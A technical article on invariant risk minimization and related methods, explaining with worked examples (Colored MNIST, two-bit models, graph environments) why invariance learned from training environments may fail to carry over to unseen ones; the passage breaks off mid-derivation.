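# Why invariant learning can fail in environments absent from the training data

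## What invariant learning is and what it assumes about new environments

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for models that must work on data unlike their training data. The training data come from several sources, and the methods keep only the input features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every source. The hope is that this relation will also hold in sources that supplied no training data.

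The usual illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a collection of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network trained on these photographs can reach a low error by labelling green pictures as cows and beige pictures as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach. The training error does not reveal the problem, because grass does predict cows in the training photographs.

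Comparing data from different sources can show that a correlation may be unreliable. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but not equally strong, while the link between the animal's shape and its name is the same. Researchers commonly lose this evidence by shuffling all the data together before training. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us".

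An *environment*, called a "domain" in many papers, is a source of data with its own distribution. Formally, environment $e$ is a probability distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Different countries, years, hospitals or cameras can be treated as different environments. In medical imaging, each scanner or type of scan may be an environment, but *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that clinical data sets often lack reliable records of which environment the data came from. Two random halves of one data set are not useful as environments because they follow the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show how the distribution changes. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can also fail, because it can destroy the relation the method is meant to find.

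The *risk* $R_e(f)$ of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss in environment $e$. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training data, whatever environment they came from. Invariant learning aims at the *worst-case risk*,

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R_e(f),$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the set of all environments that the predictor may meet. The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ are a small part of that set. No predictor can do well on every conceivable distribution, so whoever chooses $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ has already made an assumption about the future.

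An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment considered, seen or unseen, while an *environmental feature* has a relation to the label that changes between environments. Environmental features are often called "spurious" in the literature, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid the word in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* because the label may cause the feature, in which case the correlation is genuine even though it varies. They also note that the best predictor within a single environment uses environmental features. An invariant method drops them, which lowers training accuracy, to gain stability in other environments.

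### A regression small enough to do by hand

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with two inputs. The variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

Both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ with a linear rule. In an environment with variance $\sigma^2$, the best weights are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. These are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. On an equal mixture of the two, ERM gives weights of 0.0625 and 0.9375. It puts almost all the weight on $X_2$, the effect, because $X_2$ is a less noisy predictor of $Y$ than $X_1$ is.

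A regression on $X_1$ alone gives the weight 1 in both environments. Suppose an unseen environment sets $X_2$ to one million regardless of $Y$. The ERM rule is then wrong by more than 900,000, while the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ works as well as before. Minimizing the largest training risk instead of the average does not prevent this failure. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the training risks, and the rule that minimizes any such average puts a large weight on $X_2$.

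### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

The idea of using several environments in this way comes from the statistics of cause and effect. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a known property of causal models: given all the direct causes of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ stays the same when somebody interferes with any other variable, or with the causes themselves, as long as nobody interferes with $Y$. They then run the argument backwards and look for sets of variables with this stability in order to find the causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, assumes that some set $S^*$ of variables satisfies

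$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e \quad\text{in every environment } e,$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, the coefficients $\gamma^*$ are nonzero only for variables in $S^*$, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those variables and has one distribution throughout. The inputs $X^e$ may vary in any way.

The procedure tests, for every subset of the variables, whether a regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual spread in all environments, and it discards the subsets that fail. It returns the variables common to all remaining subsets. If the test has error level $\alpha$, the returned set contains nothing outside $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With a single environment, the empty set passes the test, so the procedure identifies no causes. Adding environments can enlarge the set of identifiable causes but never shrink it.

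Invariant causal prediction suits data whose columns mean something, such as the activities of genes. It does not suit photographs, where no single pixel is a cause of anything, and a search through all subsets soon becomes too long. It also requires the residuals to have one distribution everywhere, which already fails in the regression above, where the noise in $Y$ doubles. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, replaces the choice among given variables by a learned representation and asks only that the best classifier on top of it be the same in each environment:

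$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R_e(w\circ\Phi)\le R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all classifiers } w' \text{ and all } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

The representation $\Phi$ is a function that turns an input into a list of features, the classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction, and $w\circ\Phi$ applies $\Phi$ and then $w$. The sum is the ERM part. The constraint requires that no other classifier $w'$ could do better than $w$ on the same features in any training environment. If $\Phi$ included grass among the features, the best classifier for the country with 80% would differ from the best one for the country with 90%, and the constraint would not hold.

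For common loss functions, if $w$ can be any function, the constraint requires any two environments to have the same average label given $\Phi(X)=h$ for every value $h$ in the *support* of $\Phi(X)$ in both. The support is the set of values a variable can take under a given distribution. Two environments with no feature values in common satisfy the constraint automatically.

Checking the constraint takes a separate minimization in each environment, which makes IRM hard to solve directly. The practical version, *IRMv1*, turns the constraint into a penalty:

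$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[\,R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a dummy scalar, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies its output. The gradient $\nabla_w$ measures how the risk in environment $e$ would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero, no rescaling lowers the risk in that environment. $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ reduces the objective to ERM.

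In the small regression with squared loss, the ERM rule has a gradient of about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second. These cancel in the average, which is why ERM stops there, but their squares add up to 0.69, so the penalty is positive. The only linear rules with a zero gradient in both environments are $\hat Y = X_1$ and the useless rule that always predicts zero. Of these two, $\hat Y = X_1$ has the lower ERM loss, so the objective favours it.

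*Variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx) has a simpler penalty. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimize

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model, $m$ for the number of training environments and $\beta\ge 0$ for the weight of the penalty. The variance is zero when the model has the same risk in every training environment. A classifier that relies on grass will do better where 90% of the cows stand on grass than where 80% do, and V-REx charges it for the difference. If a small change between training environments already moves the risk, the argument runs, a larger change of the same sort will move it further.

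The two penalties can lead to different rules. In the regression above, the invariant rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has risk 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because $Y$ is noisier in the second, whereas the ERM rule has risks of about 0.92 and 0.96. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the ERM rule than for the invariant one. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that equal risk is a poor sign of invariance when some environments are inherently harder than others. But V-REx, unlike IRM, can respond to changes in the inputs alone.

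### The step from training environments to all environments

Both penalties look only at $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$, and the goal concerns $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$. Everything therefore rests on one assumption: *predictors that are invariant across the training environments are also invariant across all environments.*

A relation that holds because one thing causes another should survive changes elsewhere, just as the law that governs a falling apple also governs the planets. This is a serious argument for expecting invariance to extend to new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues use it in defining $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, which includes any intervention on the inputs that leaves the average of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged. Across that set, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the direct causes. But Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) observe in *Invariant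 Risk Minimization Games* that with finitely many environments other predictors can be invariant too, so the features that were invariant in training may not be the causes. A new environment, such as another hospital or country, may also fall outside $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$.

Training data cannot show whether a feature that predicts the label in every training environment will still predict it in a new one. Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish cows from camels using photographs from two countries, and in both countries every cow wears a yellow ear tag and no camel does. A classifier that relies only on the tag makes no errors in either environment, so the IRM constraint holds and the V-REx penalty is zero. The classifier might later be used only on herds that have tags, or it might be used on a farm that never adopted them. The training data are the same in both cases, so no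 penalty, statistical test or additional photographs from the same two countries can show which will happen. Holding out one training environment as a check can only reveal reliance on features that differ in that environment.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, 2021) call it "generally impossible" to use a few environments to identify the predictors that are invariant across a broad class of them, and look for extra conditions that make it possible. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (*Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, 2025) distinguish the necessary conditions for generalization from the sufficient ones. A predictor that is optimal everywhere must be optimal in each training environment, but the further conditions that would guarantee success cannot be verified with only a few training environments.

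It is also possible that the inputs contain no invariant feature to find. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, describe panels of people who answer moral questions. A person with given values answers a given question the same way on every panel, so the mechanism behind the answers is stable. The panels differ in who answers, however, and the model sees the question but not the person. Writing $u$ for the person's values,

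$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(u\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,u),$$

and the first factor changes from panel to panel even though the second does not. The relation of question to answer then shifts although nothing about the cause of the answers has changed. IRM and invariant causal prediction exclude this case by assumption.

### Three ways in which an environment can be new

How much the assumption matters depends on what is new. Sometimes a shift already seen in training grows stronger or reverses. For example, grass may appear behind 80% of the cows in one training environment and 90% in another, but behind only 10% of the test cows. The training environments then contain evidence against the environmental feature, and IRM and V-REx are attempts to use that evidence. Colored MNIST, a handwritten-digit task, follows this pattern. A digit's colour predicts its label with a strength that varies across training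 environments, and the direction of the relationship reverses at test time. Krueger and colleagues explicitly assume that the variation between training environments is representative of later variation, though later shifts may be larger.

However, the penalties don't discourage a model from relying on a feature whose relationship to the label stayed the same across the training environments, even if that relationship changes in a new one. For example, if every cow in training had an ear tag, an invariant method is no better than ERM at keeping the classifier from relying on tags, and the classifier may fail on a herd without them. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues go further and argue that IRM does no better than ERM unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones.

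Finally, the invariant feature can take new values. For example, a classifier trained on adult cattle may be given photographs of newborn calves. Body shape still determines the label, and the model may have picked the right feature, but it was never trained to label calf-like shapes. To exclude this case, Vuong and colleagues assume *causal support*, which means that every value the causal feature can take must be possible in at least one training environment. The frequency of each value may still differ between environments.

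An older pair of terms classifies these cases by which factor of $P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)$ changes. In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same; in *concept shift*, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. The calves are a covariate shift. Under pure covariate shift, the full input is already an invariant representation, so with a flexible enough model the IRM constraint excludes nothing that ERM would choose. The reversal of the grass is harder to classify. If the animal's shape completely determines the label, then $P(Y\mid X)$ for the whole photograph stays the same, and only the relation between the label and the background changes. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) use *concept shift* for this kind of change in *GOOD*, a collection of test tasks on graphs, and add that one cannot produce it without also changing $P(X)$ somewhat.

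### Environments made of graphs

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A graph is stored as a table of node features and an adjacency matrix, which records which pairs of nodes share an edge. A *graph neural network* gives each node a list of numbers and updates it over several rounds by combining it with the lists of the node's neighbours. To label a whole graph, the network then merges the lists of all nodes, for instance by adding them. Invariant methods for graphs often look for an *invariant subgraph*, a part that is supposed to determine the label in every environment, as Ma (2024) explains in *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning*. Environments can differ in structure as well as in features. Gui and colleagues divide graphs by size, by node attributes such as colour, and, for molecules,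 by *scaffold*, the core structure of rings and linkers. There are so many scaffolds that they group similar ones into one environment. When the task is to label single nodes in a large network, they divide the nodes by a publication's year, a user's language or a node's number of neighbours. In one synthetic task from GOOD, the training graphs have 6 to 45 nodes and the test graphs 68 to 155, according to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024). Gui and colleagues intend the difference between training and test data to appear in milder form among the training environments, so that a method can learn from it. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that their division into covariate and concept shift works properly only for synthetic graphs or for real graphs with artificial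 features added.

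## How the IRM penalty helps and harms on coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the best-known test of IRM, from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flip it with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label. Then they colour the image red or green according to the final label, but swap the colour with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

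A classifier that reads every digit correctly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in all three environments. A classifier that uses only colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, while IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, reached 70.8% and 66.9%. An ERM network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% at test, so IRM achieved most of the accuracy possible without colour. IRM did not remove the influence of colour entirely. The relation between the network's output and the label still differed somewhat between environments, mostly at extreme outputs, where there were few images to estimate it from.

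ERM's accuracy can fall even lower than 17.1%. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), ERM networks have 10.0% accuracy on the reversed environment, exactly what a classifier gets by using colour alone. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports how high the trained classifiers' error rates could go in an environment that assigns the colours differently. The worst-case error rate is about 0.95 for ERM and 0.65 for IRM. It is 0.90 for group DRO, which minimizes the largest loss among the training groups. IRM's rate is much the lowest of the three, but it is still higher than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

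IRM's advantage over ERM also depends on how colour becomes correlated with the label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues tested three variants of the task in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020). When the correlation came from selecting which digit-colour pairs entered the data, a case of covariate shift, IRM and ERM performed alike, as theory predicts. When a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM did better, but its test error was still 0.45, against 0.7 for ERM. IRM also did better on a mixture of that mechanism and the one in the original task.

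### Two bits in place of an image

Kamath and colleagues simplify the task to a version they can solve exactly. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ stands for the digit and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$, the digit noise. The bit $X_2$ stands for the colour and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta_e$, the colour noise of environment $e$. The two errors are independent. Since $\alpha$ is the same in every environment and $\beta_e$ varies, $X_1$ is the invariant feature and $X_2$ the environmental one. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label, so a model that always predicts 0 has a loss of 0.5 in every environment.

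With the numbers of Colored MNIST, digit noise 0.25 and colour noise 0.1 and 0.2, the two methods arrive at these predictions:

| Digit $X_1$ | Colour $X_2$ | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

Where digit and colour disagree, the ERM prediction has the sign of the colour. This helps in training, where ERM has losses of about 0.17 and 0.27 and IRM has 0.375 in both environments. At a colour noise of 0.9, however, the ERM prediction has the wrong sign 90% of the time and its loss rises to 0.985, about twice that of always predicting 0. The loss of the IRM predictor is still 0.375. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, finds the same predictor as exact IRM here when its penalty weight is very large.

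### A setting in which the penalty increases reliance on colour

In the next example, the digit is the better clue during training. Kamath and colleagues set the digit noise to 0.1 and the colour noise to 0.2 and 0.25 in training, and again use colour noise of 0.9 at test. They compare ERM with exact IRM, which allows any function as the classifier on top of the representation, and with *linear IRM*, which allows only linear classifiers. Restricting the classifier to a single multiplier, as IRMv1 does, is equivalent to allowing any linear classifier, and IRMv1 becomes linear IRM as its penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

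| Digit $X_1$ | Colour $X_2$ | ERM | Exact IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.938 | 0.8 | 0.956 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.446 | 0.8 | 0.294 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.446 | −0.8 | −0.294 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.938 | −0.8 | −0.956 |

The losses are as follows.

| Colour noise | ERM | Exact IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
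| 0.9 (test) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM at test, but their ERM predictor gives 0.30. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) also reports 0.30.) Linear IRM therefore does worse than ordinary training in the new environment, where it is meant to do better. The damage is to the model's confidence. All three predictors have the sign of the digit in every row, so each makes the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, even at test. But digit and colour disagree in 82% of test cases, and in those cases the digit is almost always right. Linear IRM's prediction there has a size of only 0.294, compared with 0.446 for ERM and 0.8 for exact IRM. Linear IRM is most confident when digit and colour agree, although the digit is then wrong half the time.

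The cause lies in the gradient condition. For a representation $\varphi$ with a multiplier $w$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ at $w=1$ is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\varphi(X)-Y)\,\varphi(X)\big]=0 .$$

Take a linear rule $\varphi(X)=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, and write $a=1-2\alpha$ for the average of $X_1Y$ and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$ for the average of $X_2Y$. The average of $X_1X_2$ is then $ab_e$, and the condition becomes

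$$w_1^2+w_2^2-a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2\,(2a\,w_1-1)=0 .$$

Only $b_e$ differs between environments. If the equation holds for two different values of $b_e$, the term that multiplies $b_e$ must vanish, and so must the rest. One way to make that term vanish is to set $w_2=0$, which leaves $w_1=0$ or $w_1=a$: the useless rule and the invariant one. The other is to set $w_1=1/(2a)$, which gives

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}} .$$

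Two further rules satisfy the condition in every environment and still use the colour. They exist when $a^2>\tfrac12$, which means digit noise below 0.1464 (or, by symmetry, above 0.8536). They do not exist at 0.25, the noise level in the original Colored MNIST, so the problem does not appear there. At 0.1 the weights are 0.625 on the digit and 0.331 on the colour, whereas ERM has 0.692 and 0.246. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this closed form after Kamath and colleagues found the solutions numerically.

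A rule that uses the colour can pass a test for invariance when its errors offset each other. When digit and colour are both $+1$, the rule predicts 0.956, which is too high because the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When the digit is $+1$ and the colour $-1$, it predicts 0.294, which is too low because the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. Scaling all outputs down would help in the first case and hurt in the second by the same amount, so a single multiplier cannot correct both errors and the gradient is zero. A nonlinear classifier could correct each output separately, but it would need different corrections in the two environments, so the rule fails exact IRM.

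Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether any non-invariant predictor satisfies both parts of their objective, and the rule above does. Their guarantee for linear models with enough training environments does not cover it, because flipping a sign differs from adding independent noise. A stricter test is whether a classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that the average label is $z$ among the inputs that receive an output $z$. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them, and this rule is not calibrated.

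Adding training environments does not remove the extra solutions. Proposition 5 of Kamath and colleagues shows that for any fixed digit noise, two environments with different colour noise already determine which predictors are invariant over all values of the colour noise, for both exact and linear IRM. This is because the gradient is a straight-line function of $\beta_e$, and a straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. Linear IRM then selects the candidate with the lowest training loss. The rule with the positive colour weight has a loss of $0.25-0.165\,b_e$, against 0.18 for the invariant rule, so its loss is lower whenever the colour noise is below about 0.28. Adding more environments in that range would not change the selection. Linear IRM would select the invariant rule if the average colour noise were between about 0.29 and 0.71, which would make colour a much weaker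 clue in the training data. Above that range, it selects the rule with the negative colour weight.

V-REx does better here. Jin and colleagues find that with a large penalty it reaches the invariant rule and a test loss of 0.18. For a linear rule, its penalty is zero only if $w_2=0$ or $w_1=1/a$. Rules with $w_1=1/a$ have a training loss of at least 0.28, which is higher than the invariant rule's, so training favours the invariant rule. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) therefore adds the V-REx penalty to IRMv1, though the combination can make tuning harder. The IRMv1 failure seen here with squared loss also occurs with the logistic loss common in classification, whenever the digit noise is below 0.077.

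### Trained networks and the choice of settings

Neural networks only partly behave as the theory for infinite data predicts. Kamath and colleagues trained fully connected networks of the original design on coloured images, 100 times for each method with random settings. With the original noise rates, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the unfavourable rates, the two methods performed about equally, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse. In the original design, the digit and the colour enter the network together. A design that processes them in separate branches is closer to the two-bit model, and there the disadvantage of IRMv1 was easier to see, especially when the researchers made colour the invariant feature instead of the digit. The disadvantage was generally weaker with logistic loss.

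These experiments used random settings because Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen their ERM settings arbitrarily but had selected their IRMv1 settings using test data. They tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training *and test* environments. *Fishr* (2021) reports that this 50-trial search selected a penalty weight of about 91,257, switched on after 190 training steps. Such a search is impossible when the test environment is truly unseen. When Kamath and colleagues instead took the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective, its test loss in the favourable setting was notably worse than that of always predicting 0. The 66.9% is therefore evidence that the penalty can lead to a good predictor, but little evidence that a user without test data would find it.

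*GRIT* (2025) tightens the earlier protocol. It keeps the same noise rates for training and test but validates on separate digits with colour noise of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and uses the test digits only for the final evaluation. Choosing a penalty and its strength is still difficult, and Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, describe it as a matter of empirical search. In a simplified model, they show why penalties with the same aim behave so differently as their weight grows. Some remove an environmental feature completely at a finite weight, while others shrink it but don't fully remove it at any finite weight.

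Choe, Ham and Park (2020) found in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRMv1 does better when the colour correlation varies more between training environments. The two-bit model explains why. At the ERM solution, the gradients in two equally large environments cancel, and each is proportional to the difference in colour noise, so the penalty grows with the square of that difference. When the colour noise is nearly the same in both environments, the penalty for relying on colour is very small.

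*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM, run with its inventors' code, did no better than ERM on another set of coloured digits, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. Each label had two colours, in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. If the labels had no colours in common, colour identified the label without error in both environments, so an invariance penalty could not discourage a model from using it.

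### Two invariant predictors and the wrong choice between them

So far the fault has lain with the linear version. Kamath and colleagues also construct a case in which exact IRM identifies all the right invariances and still picks a poor predictor. There are two inputs, each with the values $-1$, $0$ and $+1$. The three values of $X_1$ are always equally likely. For $X_2$, the value 0 has probability $\tfrac13+2\theta$ and each of the others $\tfrac13-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$ and identifies the environment. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and its average satisfies

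$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1]=0.3\,X_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_2]=0.3\,X_2$$

in every environment. Given both inputs together, however, the average label depends on $\theta$. An invariant predictor may thus use $X_1$ or $X_2$ but not both. Proposition 6 states this and adds that almost any two environments suffice to establish it.

With squared loss, the candidates are $f_1=0.3X_1$, with loss 0.47, and $f_2=0.3X_2$, with loss $0.47+0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all training environments, $f_2$ has the lower loss in each of them and IRM selects it. But as $\theta$ approaches $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ is almost always 0, so it carries almost no information. The loss of $f_2$ then approaches 0.5, the same as for no prediction, while the loss of $f_1$ stays at 0.47.

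The numbers are close together, but here, unlike in the earlier example, the relation between feature and label never changes, in training or afterwards. The feature takes an informative value more often in some environments than in others, and the IRM constraint does not depend on how often it does. Kamath and colleagues consider a stronger requirement, that the joint distribution of label and representation be the same in every environment. This would select $f_1$, but no representation can satisfy it when the share of positive labels differs between environments, as the share of sick patients does between hospitals. The V-REx penalty would also favour $f_1$ over $f_2$, because the risk of $f_1$ is constant, but it would choose wrongly in cases where equal risk is a poor criterion.

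### When invariance carries over to new environments

In both examples, the predictors that were invariant in training were also invariant in all other environments. Kamath and colleagues ask what guarantees this. They describe each environment by a parameter $\theta$, such as a date or a temperature, and let the distribution of the data depend on it.

Invariant learning can fail in unseen environments even when the distribution changes continuously. Proposition 7 proves this with the two bits. As $\theta$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac14$, the digit noise stays at 0.1 while the colour noise rises from 0 to 0.3. From there to $\theta=1$, the colour noise stays at 0.3 while the digit noise rises from 0.1 to 1. Suppose the training data cover all of the infinitely many environments with $\theta$ below $\tfrac14$, with unlimited data from each. The digit is invariant across these environments, and the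 rule $0.8X_1$ is the right one to learn. Beyond $\tfrac14$, the digit gradually stops predicting the label and then predicts its opposite, and nothing in the training environments indicates that this will happen.

Proposition 8 excludes such turns by requiring the dependence on $\theta$ to be *analytic*. A function is analytic if, around each point, it equals a power series, a sum of powers of the variable with fixed coefficients. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are examples. The exact values of an analytic function on any short interval determine it everywhere. If the probability of each combination of input and label is analytic in $\theta$, the range of $\theta$ is open and in one piece, and inputs and labels take finitely many values, then almost any two training environments are enough to determine exactly which predictors satisfy exact IRM in all environments. The exceptions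 are coincidences, such as two values of $\theta$ at which a varying relation happens to agree. For linear IRM, and for exact IRM with infinitely many possible inputs, the proof needs a continuous range of training environments.

A physical quantity such as temperature may well affect a sensor analytically, at least while the sensor is working. Differences between hospitals or countries are harder to model this way, because there may be no small set of numbers that describes them all, and a hospital changes abruptly when it buys a new scanner or adopts a new diagnostic rule. Finitely many observations cannot show whether the variation is analytic, since both analytic and non-analytic functions will pass through the same points.

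Even where the assumption is true it may give little protection. Let the digit noise be

$$\alpha(\theta)=0.1+\frac{0.8}{1+e^{-100(\theta-0.5)}} .$$

This function is analytic. Below $\theta=\tfrac14$ it differs from 0.1 by at most about one part in a hundred billion, but near $\theta=1$ it is 0.9, so the digit usually predicts the wrong label there. Proposition 8 holds here because the digit is not strictly invariant in training and exact IRM would reject it, although no data set is large enough to detect the variation.

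### Exact invariance and noisy data

A feature that is invariant in the population looks slightly variable in any finite sample, so a method that requires exact equality will reject it. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with digit noise of 0.25 and three environments with colour noise of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Given the exact distributions, both versions of IRM learn the invariant rule. They then imitate sampling error by changing the digit noise to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and the colour noise to 0.105, 0.195 and 0.302. Linear IRM now returns the predictor that is always 0, because each environment gives one equation for a linear rule's two weights, and three slightly inconsistent equations generally share only the zero solution.

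Unlike exact IRM, IRMv1 allows small violations of its constraint. On the perturbed environments, it behaves much as before while $\lambda$ is moderate, but its predictions drop abruptly to zero as $\lambda$ grows. A larger $\lambda$ is therefore safe only with more data. Ahuja and colleagues quantify this for linear and polynomial models with sufficiently varied environments. If the penalty may be as large as $\epsilon$, a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ brings the learned weights to within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the desired ones. Halving the distance takes about sixteen times as much data. For exact IRM, Kamath and colleagues propose a similar tolerance, under which the classifier need only come within $\epsilon$ of the best loss in each environment, but they leave open how to implement it.

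More data will not help if the environments differ in how clearly they show the features. Jin and colleagues add a little random noise to both inputs in the unfavourable two-bit setting, with a slightly different mean and spread in each training environment. Photographs of dogs would have similar noise if snow covered part of the dog in one environment and water did in another. With an unlimited penalty weight, IRMv1 and V-REx both end at the zero predictor, which has a loss of 0.5. For IRMv1 this happens only above a weight of about 40 million, far beyond the weights used in the experiments on coloured digits. Over much of the range below that, the noise can make IRMv1 rely on the colour even more than it does with clean inputs. Jin and colleagues propose equalizing the correlation between prediction and label across environments, instead of the loss or its gradient. Noise that is independent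 of the label leaves this correlation unchanged, and their method keeps a test loss of 0.1805, almost the same as the invariant rule's.

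## How many training environments a linear model needs

Colored MNIST has one environmental feature, colour, and two training environments are enough to show that the relation between colour and label varies. A photograph has many such features, including background, lighting and camera angle, and each can vary in its own way. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated how many environments IRM needs as the number of environmental features grows, in a model simple enough to allow an exact answer.

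In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, the invariant features $z_c$ and the environmental features $z_e$ follow normal distributions:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

There are $d_c$ invariant and $d_e$ environmental features. The identity matrix $I$ means that, given the label, features of the same kind are independent and have equal variance. The quantities $\eta$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ. The learner sees only $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information. In this section $f$ is linear, so each input is a weighted sum of all the features. A linear representation can undo this mixing, so the analysis can treat $z_c$ and $z_e$ as if the learner saw them directly. Data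 within each environment are unlimited, so the only limit is the number of environments.

Theorem 5.1 shows that the outcome depends on whether the number of training environments $E$ exceeds $d_e$. If $E>d_e$, and certain coincidences among the environments are absent, then every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the environmental features. IRM then finds the *optimal invariant predictor*, which is the best predictor that uses only $z_c$. If $E\le d_e$ and the training means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features, and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM selects it or something like it. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the second case to be the usual one, because complex data are likely to have far more environmental features than there are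 environments.

The proof constructs the misleading representation. For a single feature with mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$, the best coefficient in a logistic classifier is $2m/s^2$. Take a direction $p$ of length 1 in the space of environmental features such that

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{in every training environment,}$$

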